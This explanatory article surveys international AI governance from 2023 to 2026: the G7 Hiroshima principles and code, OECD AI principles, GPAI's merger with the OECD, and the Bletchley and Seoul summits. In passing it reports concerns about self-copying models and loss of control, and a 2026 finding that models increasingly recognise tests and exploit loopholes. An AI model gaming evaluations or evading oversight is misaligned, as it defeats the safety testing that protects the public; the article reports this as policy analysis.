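# The Hiroshima, GPAI, Bletchley and Seoul processes, and whether like-minded countries can agree on common AI principles

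## The four forums and how they are related

In 2023 and 2024, governments wrote several sets of international principles for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), especially the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The principles came from four forums: the Group of Seven (G7), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), and a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. All seven G7 governments take part in all four. No forum includes every country, and officials and scholars have argued ever since about whether states that consider themselves like-minded can agree on common principles for a technology that others also build and use.

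### Who convenes them and who may join

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union (EU) also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff. The presidency rotates each year, and the country that holds it hosts the meetings and largely sets the agenda. Japan held the presidency in 2023 and Italy in 2024. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the group's work on AI to a ministers' meeting in 2016, also under a Japanese presidency. The Hiroshima AI Process, which began in May 2023 and led to guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, therefore continued earlier work. Outsiders cannot apply to join the G7, but since 2024 they have been able to support the Hiroshima texts through a Friends Group. Natorski counted 54 states and the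 EU in the Friends Group, including the G7 members.

The OECD is a treaty organisation based in Paris with 38 member countries, most of them wealthy market economies. Its governing Council adopts standards, and a digital policy committee of member governments prepares those on AI. Becoming a member takes years, but a country can adhere to the OECD's AI principles without joining. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine had done so by December 2023, and the EU later followed, bringing the total to 47 adherents (OECD, 2024). Unlike the G7, the OECD has a standing secretariat, which drafted the background report on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) from which the Hiroshima talks started.

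GPAI grew out of the G7. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and G7 leaders took note of the plan at Biarritz in August 2019, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. Fourteen countries and the EU founded the partnership on 15 June 2020 to do applied research. Experts from government, industry, universities and civil society worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. The partnership had support centres in Montréal and Paris and a secretariat at the OECD. Membership rose to 29, but the partnership struggled. Natorski points to French and Canadian dominance of its structure, uncertain budgets and an unclear mandate. In July 2024 its ministers announced that GPAI would continue as an "integrated partnership" with the OECD. Its 44 member countries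 now include all OECD members and Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Members admit newcomers by consensus, so any one of them can block a candidate.

The summits have no members. A host government picks the subject and sends the invitations. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, with Britain as co-chair, and France and India followed in February 2025 and February 2026. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes a shift from ad hoc gatherings to a recurring process. Attendance still varies, even within one summit. In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration on the first day, while the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2024) listed representatives of 30 countries for the ministers' session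 on the second.

### The common ancestor

Much of the wording these forums share comes from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A group of more than 50 experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to outline it. Government delegates then turned the outline into a draft, which the Council adopted on 22 May 2019. South Korea chaired both stages. Natorski reports, based on an interview with a government representative at the OECD, that the chairman steered the debate toward a framework the United States could accept.

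The Recommendation has two halves, and people usually call the whole of it the OECD AI Principles. The first half contains five principles for everyone who builds or operates AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which also takes in privacy and fair treatment;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
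- accountability.

The second half gives governments five tasks: invest in research, foster the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, shape a policy environment that works across borders, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally.

In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a larger group than the G7 that includes China, Russia and India, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI. A year later, in the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published by the UK government, GPAI's founders described their shared democratic values "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI". In December 2023 G7 ministers wrote that the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct both built on the OECD AI Principles.

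The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 the Council changed the definition of an "AI system", partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. In May 2024 it made broader changes, adding provisions on misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and asking for mechanisms to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. By then the OECD and the Hiroshima process were influencing each other. To prepare the second revision, the OECD sent adherents questions about advanced AI taken from a questionnaire for the Hiroshima process (OECD, 2024).

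Bletchley has the weakest link to the 2019 principles, which cover AI of every kind, from credit scoring to translation. The British hosts wanted to discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and the risks of catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Their concern about those risks came mostly from sources other than the principles.

### Timeline, May 2023 to December 2024

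Governments usually named earlier texts when they adopted a new one, so readers can trace which texts built on which. The UK government published the Bletchley texts and most of those from Seoul.

- 20 May 2023: G7 leaders in Hiroshima tell ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI.
- 7 September 2023: G7 digital ministers promise guiding principles and a code of conduct, citing the OECD Recommendation and the leaders' Hiroshima communiqué.
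- 30 October 2023: G7 leaders welcome the finished principles and code, cite the September statement, and look forward to the British summit.
- 1 November 2023: 28 countries, China among them, and the EU agree on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They cite no earlier AI text by name.
- 2 November 2023: ten of those countries and the EU agree with AI companies on *Safety Testing* (2023), citing the Bletchley Declaration.
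- 8 November 2023: the OECD Council revises its definition of an AI system.
- 1 December 2023: G7 ministers endorse a Comprehensive Policy Framework for the Hiroshima process, citing the OECD AI Principles and the G7 statements of September and October.
- 13 December 2023: in GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), ministers cite the OECD Recommendation, the G7 leaders' October statement and the Bletchley Declaration.
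- 3 May 2024: the OECD revises its principles after a five-year review.
- 21 May 2024: leaders of ten countries and the EU adopt the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), citing the Bletchley summit, the Hiroshima code and the updated OECD principles. In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they cite the Bletchley statement on testing.
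- 22 May 2024: ministers of 27 countries and the EU, without China, adopt the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), citing the Bletchley summit.
- 3–4 July 2024: GPAI ministers in New Delhi announce the partnership with the OECD, cite its Recommendation, and mention the Hiroshima process and the Bletchley and Seoul summits.
- 23 October 2024: New Zealand joins the Bletchley Declaration.
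- 4 December 2024: GPAI ministers in Belgrade recall the July declaration.

The Bletchley Declaration is the exception. Its signatories noted the relevance of "common principles and codes of conduct" without naming any, although the G7 had published such documents two days earlier. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) did name the OECD Recommendation, GPAI and the Hiroshima principles and code, and reported an expectation that the Hiroshima texts would set a baseline for leading developers. A likely explanation is that China, which does not belong to the G7, the OECD or GPAI, signed the declaration, whereas the UK could issue a chair's summary without other countries' signatures.

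The four forums form what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue, with none placed above the others. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, compare AI governance to the internet, which has many hubs and no centre. G7 ministers borrowed the OECD's language when they cited it, but no rule required them to. The G7 also could not order the OECD or a summit host to adopt its code.

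### Declarations, commitments, standards and treaties

The documents in the timeline differ in who makes the promise and in what happens if someone breaks it. In declarations such as those from Bletchley and Seoul, governments state shared views and intentions. A government that ignores a declaration faces political consequences at most. An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding either, but it is slightly stronger because the OECD expects adherents to do their best to carry it out, and the responsible committee has to report to the Council on how they are doing.

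Voluntary commitments are promises about one's own conduct, and in this field companies usually make them. At Seoul, sixteen AI developers made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover testing, security and the handling of severe risks. The Hiroshima code of conduct is a hybrid because governments wrote it but each company decides whether to commit to it.

Technical standards are more detailed. Specialists in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization describe how to do something, such as manage the risks of an AI system, precisely enough that an auditor can check the result. Companies adopt a standard by choice unless a law or contract requires it. At Hiroshima, the G7 leaders called for such standards for trustworthy AI, as Reuters' *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI* (2023) reported.

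None of the four forums has produced a treaty, which would create legal obligations for the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, in 2024. The United States, Canada and Japan took part in drafting it.

### Who counts as like-minded

Governments use "like-minded" for states that say they share a commitment to democracy, human rights and the rule of law, but nobody keeps a list of them. In September 2023 the G7 ministers extended the term to "like-minded emerging economies and developing countries" without naming any.

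The countries counted as like-minded vary between forums, as India's case shows. India was a founding member of GPAI in 2020 and endorsed the statement on shared democratic values. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. The next day Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced that "like-minded governments" had agreed with companies to test new models before release. That group included Singapore but not India. Six weeks later GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi, with India about to take the chair, and reaffirmed principles rooted in democratic values. India's political system had not changed in the meantime, and the participants in the testing agreement wrote of working with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". This suggests that more than shared values decided which governments were included.

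Countries that share values can also regulate AI differently. *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the G7 countries' approaches ranged from strict, comprehensive laws to guidelines for single sectors. The G7 ministers accepted these differences by letting each jurisdiction apply the Hiroshima principles through legislation, voluntary commitments or a mixture.

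### Agreement in words, in practice and in law

Whether like-minded countries can agree on common AI principles depends on what counts as agreement. States agree in words when they sign the same text, and anyone can check this against the text and the list of signatories.

Countries agree in practice when they act on a shared text in comparable ways, for example by asking developers for similar tests. This is much harder to establish than agreement on the text itself. The OECD reported in April 2024 that 41 adherents to its AI principles had a national AI strategy, up from only a few countries in 2017, and counted about 850 policy initiatives among adherents. It concluded that governments were implementing the principles. But the governments had supplied this information themselves, and a country might well have written an AI strategy even if the OECD had never adopted any principles.

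Agreement in law means that the parties are legally bound by the same rule. The OECD's definition of an AI system is now legally binding in some places, although the OECD Council agreed on the wording in November 2023 as part of a non-binding text. EU lawmakers then adopted the definition for the AI Act, the EU's binding regulation on AI, and negotiators adopted it for the Council of Europe's convention. The definition therefore has legal force in the EU but remains a recommendation for an OECD member with no such statute or treaty obligation.

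## What the Hiroshima AI Process and GPAI produced

The G7 took just over five months to turn its leaders' instruction into finished principles for AI developers. GPAI, which was supposed to help, spent much of that year negotiating over its own secretariat and had merged with the OECD's AI programme by mid-2024.

### From the summit to the leaders' statement

At their Hiroshima summit on 20 May 2023, G7 leaders launched the process and adopted an action plan for making different countries' tools for trustworthy AI work together. Digital ministers had issued the plan three weeks earlier, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *G7 Action Plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI*. Over the summer, OECD staff compiled the governments' main worries about generative AI, which included disinformation, copyright, privacy, fairness and security.

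On 7 September, G7 digital ministers published ten draft principles. Negotiators then strengthened some parts of the draft and weakened others before leaders welcomed the final version on 30 October. The draft asked developers to take safety measures before release, while the final text asks them to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Negotiators also added incident reporting and physical security, and removed the words "endeavor to" from the request that developers find and fix vulnerabilities after release.

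Other passages became weaker. Developers now have to mark AI-generated content only "where technically feasible", and "alignment with" recognised technical standards became "where appropriate, adoption of" them. The eleventh principle, on training data, personal data and intellectual property, was new. In September, ministers had said only that they were still considering those issues.

### The eleven principles and the code of conduct

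The leaders welcomed two documents built on the same eleven principles. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* lists them, each with a short explanation. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats them as "actions" and explains most in more detail. The principles are easiest to follow from development through release to a developer's wider duties, although the G7 did not sort them by stage and several apply throughout a system's life.

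A developer should test its system for risks before release, using both its own staff and independent outsiders (principle 1). One method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The developer should write and disclose policies for managing risk and protecting privacy (principle 5). It should guard against hackers, intruders and disloyal employees (principle 6), which may include securing the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. It should also manage the quality of its training data to reduce harmful bias, and protect personal data and intellectual property (principle 11).

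The code is most specific about testing. Developers should test in secure environments and at several checkpoints, particularly before release, and keep technical documentation up to date. They should pay attention to seven kinds of risk:

- help with developing or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems;
- dangers to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
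- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, for example through disinformation;
- chain reactions that could harm an entire city, field of activity or community.

The code lists self-copying models, a fairly unusual concern for a diplomatic text in 2023, alongside bias and privacy, which governments had discussed for years. But developers commit only to "devote attention to" these risks "as appropriate", so a company could choose not to test for one of them and still argue that it was following the code.

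The security section of the code is firmer. Developers should keep model weights in a secure environment with limited access, run a programme to detect insider threats, and have a process for managing vulnerabilities. They should also train staff in the company's risk practices. On data, the G7 added safeguards for copyrighted content and tests to ensure that systems do not reveal confidential information. But the code is weaker than the principles on openness about training data. The principles call for "appropriate transparency of training datasets", while the code lists transparency as one of several measures that a developer "could" take.

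Once a system is on the market, its developer should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and act on what it finds (principle 2). It should publish a report on each significant new release, covering the system's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses (principle 3). It should share information about risks and incidents, including attempts to get around safeguards, with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society (principle 4). It should also help people recognise AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, which are hidden signals in a text or image (principle 7).

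Here the G7 used the code mainly to list what a good report contains: details of safety, security and human rights evaluations, significant limits on performance, an assessment of effects such as bias and loss of privacy, and the results of red-teaming. An outsider can check a published report against that list, which is not possible with most of the other actions. The G7 also suggested prizes and bounties for people who report weaknesses, and asked developers to share information with public authorities "as appropriate", in ways that protect intellectual property.

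The remaining principles concern a developer's duties to society. Developers should prioritize research on reducing risks (principle 8) and AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges, such as climate change, health and education (principle 9). They should also contribute to international technical standards and use them where appropriate (principle 10). In the code, the G7 named research topics, including the protection of children and the environmental impact of AI. It also asked developers to choose priority problems with community groups and to work on standards that help people tell AI-generated content from other content. It is almost impossible to show that a large AI company has broken principle 9, because almost any of them can point to a project in medicine or education, and the G7 did not specify how much effort counts as a priority.

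### Thresholds, deadlines and enforcement

A developer cannot tell from either document whether it applies to a particular model. The G7 described advanced AI systems only as "including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems" (a foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks). It set no threshold for computing power or measured ability, and it did not define a "significant" release or an "unreasonable" risk.

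The closest thing to a red line is the statement in the preambles that organisations should not develop or deploy AI in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism, or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. Neither document gives a measure of "substantial", so each company decides for itself whether its risks qualify. The wording also differs slightly between the two. The principles rule out developing or deploying AI in ways that "enable" criminal misuse, while the code rules out only ways that "promote" it, and a general-purpose chatbot could easily enable such misuse without promoting it.

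Neither document sets any deadlines, including for companies to report dangerous flaws or publish transparency reports. The G7 gave no one the power to inspect or penalise developers. It promised only to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms", which led to a voluntary reporting framework in 2025.

These gaps made agreement easier. A government could accept both documents without changing any laws, because the G7 left each jurisdiction free to implement them in its own way. The G7 also presented them as guidance for companies to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. This probably explains much of why agreement came so quickly. Still, the G7 governments agreed on a fairly concrete list of dangers and on what a safety report should contain, and a regulator or auditor could build on both.

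### From developers to all AI actors

On 1 December 2023, G7 digital ministers combined the results into the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It has four parts: the OECD's report on generative AI, the guiding principles, the code of conduct, and joint projects. G7 leaders endorsed the framework five days later.

The main change was who should follow the principles. The October version already covered the use of AI as well as its development, but it addressed mainly developers. In December, ministers extended it to "all AI actors", meaning everyone involved in designing, deploying, providing or using advanced AI. They acknowledged that some elements apply only to developers. For example, a hospital that buys access to a chatbot cannot secure the model's weights, but it can watch for incidents and report them. Ministers also said that people who use open-source systems are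 not exempt.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, a separate text, adds a twelfth principle for this wider audience. Under it, AI actors should seek to improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, other people's, including their understanding of how AI can worsen disinformation. They should also cooperate to identify new risks. The code of conduct still applies only to developers, so a company that only uses advanced AI has the principles but no matching set of actions to commit to.

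The joint projects were the smallest part. The G7 backed a competition to find ways of countering disinformation, the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, which the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) were organising. The G7 also expected projects from a new GPAI centre in Tokyo.

Ministers called the package "the first successful international framework" of its kind and took it as proof that "democracies can act quickly". Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* also welcomes it as a promising sign of international alignment. The ministers' claim about speed is fair, but these were a small group of governments with a long record of working together, and they borrowed the package's foundations from the OECD and left implementation to each member. Their speed here is therefore little evidence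 of how quickly they could agree on binding rules.

### The Friends Group

The ministers' work plan for 2024 included winning support from other governments. On 2 May 2024, at an OECD meeting in Paris, Japanese Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. It started with 49 countries and regions, according to *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined before the end of the year, according to *News & Updates*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) counted 57 countries and the EU in October 2025. By March 2026 the group had 66 members, including the EU.

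Joining the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group commits a government to very little. *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes the group as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process. Members meet to exchange information, but they do not promise to write the principles into law or to make companies in their territory follow the code.

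That low bar helps explain the group's membership. The May 2025 list includes Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam, but not China. None of these five members is a liberal democracy, and Laos and Viet Nam are one-party states. Yet under the Hiroshima texts, organisations should respect democracy and human rights, and G7 ministers had presented the texts as an achievement of democracies. For these five countries, at least, joining is better evidence of interest in AI cooperation, or in good relations with Japan, than of shared political values.

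Members met in person in Tokyo in February 2025 and again in March 2026. At the first meeting Japan launched a parallel Partners' Community for companies and international organisations, which had 38 members a year later. By June 2025 its members included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management.

Thirty-four members, about half of the Friends Group, took part in the 2026 meeting, nine of them at ministerial level (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting*, 2026). Indonesia, Peru and Switzerland, all absent from the 2025 list, sent ministers. Brazil attended as an observer. The World Bank, which co-hosted the meeting with the OECD, announced an academy to help developing countries build AI skills. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) also issued an action plan for the coming year,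 which members are to carry out "on a voluntary basis". The group has therefore grown steadily, but its members' obligations have not changed since 2024.

### GPAI's New Delhi declaration

GPAI took part in the Hiroshima talks as a "knowledge partner". Two weeks after the G7 finished its framework, GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi, where all 29 members adopted a declaration on 13 December 2023. They agreed on it after about four hours of discussion, according to Jain (2023), *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence*, which reported on a briefing by the Indian minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar. Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023) reported that the meeting lasted four and a half hours.

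GPAI did not publish an account of who disagreed with whom, but the wording of the declaration gives some hints. India, the incoming chair, wanted members to share access to computing power, datasets and software. The ministers wrote that they "support the intention of India" to promote such projects, provided the projects comply with intellectual property and data protection law, but they offered no resources of their own. India also gained sustainable agriculture as a new priority theme for the partnership. Ministers wanted more low- and middle-income countries to join, but on the basis of "our shared values".

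They also promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity", a phrase that reflected a dispute over money and administration. The OECD had hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Members had tried all year to negotiate a replacement and failed, according to a GPAI concept note (2024). In New Delhi they had little choice but to extend the old agreement for six months, to 30 June 2024.

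Chandrasekhar told reporters that a smaller group of members would spend the next few months working out broad principles and guardrails for regulating AI. GPAI convened a small working group in January 2024, with 18 members at first, but its task was to decide GPAI's future.

### Why GPAI gave up its separate existence

The working group met five times and offered two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint body with the OECD and keep the GPAI name. On 7 March 2024 the member governments' representatives on GPAI's executive council chose the joint body. They approved the final plan on 26 June and gave ministers two days to object in writing, with silence counting as consent. The hosting arrangement was due to expire two days after the deadline for objections.

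The expiring agreement explains the timing, but not why members passed up the chance to become fully independent. The best account of that decision is *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank. It traces GPAI's trouble to the original Franco-Canadian design. The centres in Montréal and Paris oversaw nearly all the substantive work, so other members felt little ownership of it. Other governments also found it almost impossible to fund that work, because it meant giving money to the Canadian or French government. To attract members, GPAI had let them expect that contributions would be small, optional or in kind. Funding was unstable as a result, and staff left often.

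The members had also never agreed on what GPAI was for. Many of its experts expected to recommend policy to governments. The United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that governments would make policy in bodies such as the OECD, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The experts were frustrated and produced few useful results. Meanwhile, the OECD's own network of experts was doing much of the practical work, including a classification of AI systems and a project to track AI incidents. An independent GPAI would therefore have had to compete with its former host for the same specialists.

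Cost also favoured the merger. Members had been paying EUR 54,000 towards the secretariat. Under the merger, countries outside the OECD would pay EUR 20,000 a year, and OECD countries would contribute through their normal dues. These figures come from GPAI's secretariat, which sat at the OECD and had an interest in staying there. But it wrote the plan at the members' request, and the members had already chosen the merger in March.

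Ministers announced the result in New Delhi on 3 July 2024. The OECD (2024) described the 44 members as countries that "share similar approaches to AI opportunities and risks". GPAI ministers had pledged seven months earlier to strengthen GPAI's independence, but they now mentioned the pledge only as something they had said the previous year.

Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge* (2024), a news report, was less positive about the merger than Brookings was. It described GPAI as having become just another OECD programme, though one in which countries outside the OECD have a say. The partnership's rules support both parts of that description. All members, including countries outside the OECD such as India and Senegal, have equal rights and decide by consensus, so India can block a GPAI report. A plenary of all members does most of the work, and ministers meet as a council to set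 the partnership's direction. But the partnership operates under the OECD's rules of procedure. Its budget, which pays for the staff who write its reports, is part of the OECD budget, on which India has no vote.

### Belgrade and after

The merged partnership held its first ministerial council in Belgrade on 4 December 2024. In the GPAI declaration, ministers recommitted themselves to the OECD's principles and added no new ones. They also listed topics for future work, such as employment, biotechnology and data protection, and confirmed that the body's name was still GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

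The 44 governments all accept the OECD principles, and the declaration committed them to nothing new, but the meeting's summary record (GPAI, 2025) shows that they still had differences over the text. Someone suggested citing UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The chair declined because members were "not fully aligned" on it, although GPAI ministers had reaffirmed the recommendation in New Delhi five months earlier, in July. One possible reason is that the partnership now included OECD countries that had not belonged to GPAI when it drafted the July text. GPAI did not publish the objectors' names. Another delegation added a written note limiting how it understood the word "gender", and one needed more time for approval at home, so the declaration took effect only later.

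According to the OECD's *GPAI Declarations*, ministers have adopted no declaration since. They had planned to meet in Bratislava at the end of 2025. In February 2026 they met in New Delhi alongside the AI summit there, and the co-chairs, Singapore and South Korea, issued a summary in their own names.

That summary, from GPAI (2026), lists mostly practical work. The partnership is expanding its database of national AI policies and collecting live data on computing capacity and investment. It is studying AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and preparing a toolkit to help governments design AI policy. It also supports the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code. This is close to the role the United States originally wanted for GPAI.

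Malta and Saudi Arabia joined at the same meeting, bringing the partnership to 46 countries and the EU. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a country must adhere to the OECD's AI principles to qualify and show that it plays an active role in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights". None of the 44 governments already in the partnership, which include every member of the G7, vetoed Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy.

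## What the Bletchley and Seoul summits produced

The summits included governments outside both the G7 and the OECD, most importantly China's. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, China and the United States both agreed to a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. Six months later, governments meeting in Seoul wrote more specific texts, but China signed none of them.

### The Bletchley Declaration

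The UK government published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit. In it, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable AI models create their own risks, beyond familiar problems such as bias and loss of privacy. Like the G7, they defined these "frontier" systems without a measurable threshold. Their definition covered highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced existing ones, as well as narrower systems that could also cause harm.

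The signatories saw two ways a frontier model could do serious damage: someone could misuse it deliberately, or its developers could fail to make it act as people intend. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and thought frontier AI could also make disinformation worse. They wrote that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic", and that it is hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do. In its chair's summary, the UK government reported "a range of views" among participants on which risks should come first. Some participants suggested that AI's wider effects on society might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality.

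The Bletchley signatories said that everyone has a part in making AI safe, but that developers of frontier models have "a particularly strong responsibility". They said these developers should test and evaluate their systems, and encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a CSIS commentary by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson, describes this as a call for developers to submit their models for safety testing. That goes further than what the signatories wrote, because they did not ask developers to hand their models to anyone.

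The 28 countries included the whole G7, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not Russia. The British hosts evidently wanted a group this varied. According to their summary, many participants thought that frontier risks required governments to "look beyond traditional groupings" and work with countries whose views and interests differ from their own.

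Such a group could agree partly because the Declaration left nearly every decision to national governments. Each country would classify risks and set policies on frontier AI in its own way, and the signatories recognised that their policies might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Even the promise to act on frontier risks applies only "as appropriate". The firmest joint commitments were to study the risks together, support an international network of safety research, and meet again in 2024. A government could plausibly claim to be following the Declaration whether it licensed every frontier model or only funded some research.

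### Government testing and the ideas left for later

The second day's agreement on testing was more concrete but involved fewer governments. The leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from nine AI companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one. All the companies were American except France's Mistral AI.

Under the plan, which the UK government published as a statement by the chair, each government would ensure that outsiders tested the frontier models developed in its country for dangers to national security, public safety and society, both before and after release. When it was safe, governments would share the results with other countries where the developer planned to offer the model. A country with no leading developer would therefore depend on what the United States or another home government chose to share. Governments would later work towards shared testing methods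 and standards.

The companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. But the participants did not settle what should happen if a model failed a test, and governments gained no power to delay a release. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which was to have its evaluations ready for the models due in 2024. Its access to American models still depends partly on the US government. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the US government had dropped a request that American labs withhold new models from the institute.

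Participants at Bletchley also raised stronger measures, which they left for later summits. Several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Another proposal was for governments to presume a model dangerous until someone had shown it to be safe. This rule might apply to every new model or only to those above a certain level of capability. Participants also discussed government tests during training, limits on how often a model may fail or surprise its operators, and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. Thresholds returned at Seoul, but mainly as limits that companies would set for themselves.

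### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI. The UK government chose Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead it. According to the government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Bengio's team would summarise existing research and identify gaps, but would not recommend policies. A panel of experts representing the participating countries would advise the team.

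In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the inspiration for the report. The ban on recommendations makes the report easier to support, because governments with opposite policies can nominate experts to the same expert panel. The panel gives technical feedback, and the writers decide the content. But because the report makes no recommendations, a government that backs it has not accepted any principle for developers to follow.

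The report has had two full editions so far. An interim version came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed on 29 January 2025. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from Bengio's research institute, counts 96 experts on the team, nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

One report a year soon proved too slow. In the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published that October, Bengio explained that significant changes could happen within months or even weeks. The update covered models that reason step by step and work on their own for longer, and what those abilities meant for biological risks, cybersecurity and human oversight. A second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November, according to the Australian Department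 of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025).

For the second full edition, in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the subject to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright as separate topics, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel. Their findings bear directly on the testing plan from Bletchley, because models had become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so evaluators could miss a dangerous capability before release.

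China stayed involved and is on the published list of countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition of the report. The United States, an original member of the like-minded group, is not on the list and declined to back the report after supporting the first edition.

### What governments agreed at Seoul

The Seoul summit of May 2024 was smaller. Leaders met online on 21 May, and ministers met in person the next day. They produced three texts, all of which appear in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

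Leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration. They treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, whereas the British had built the Bletchley summit around safety. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that the broader agenda diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive.

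The leaders sought "interoperability" rather than common rules. They wanted different national systems to work together well enough that a company, for example, would not have to start again in each country. They also backed the creation of more AI safety institutes, promised to include a wide range of countries and groups in the discussion, and committed themselves to protecting democratic values and the rule of law. Otherwise they mostly endorsed work that other bodies had already done or begun, including a UN General Assembly resolution on trustworthy AI.

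The Statement of Intent, an annex to the Declaration, is about the science of testing. The same leaders wanted their institutes to develop compatible methods, and they listed steps that this "may include":

- exchanging information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks;
- monitoring harms and safety incidents;
- creating evaluations and datasets together;
- setting up shared technical resources.

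They also said they aimed to form an international network. The statement lets each government decide what to share, and a country could sign it without having an institute. CSIS still counted this cooperation among the summit's substantive results, because Japan, South Korea and Canada had recently announced institutes to join the British and American ones. The network soon existed, at least formally, with ten initial members that agreed on a joint mission statement, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

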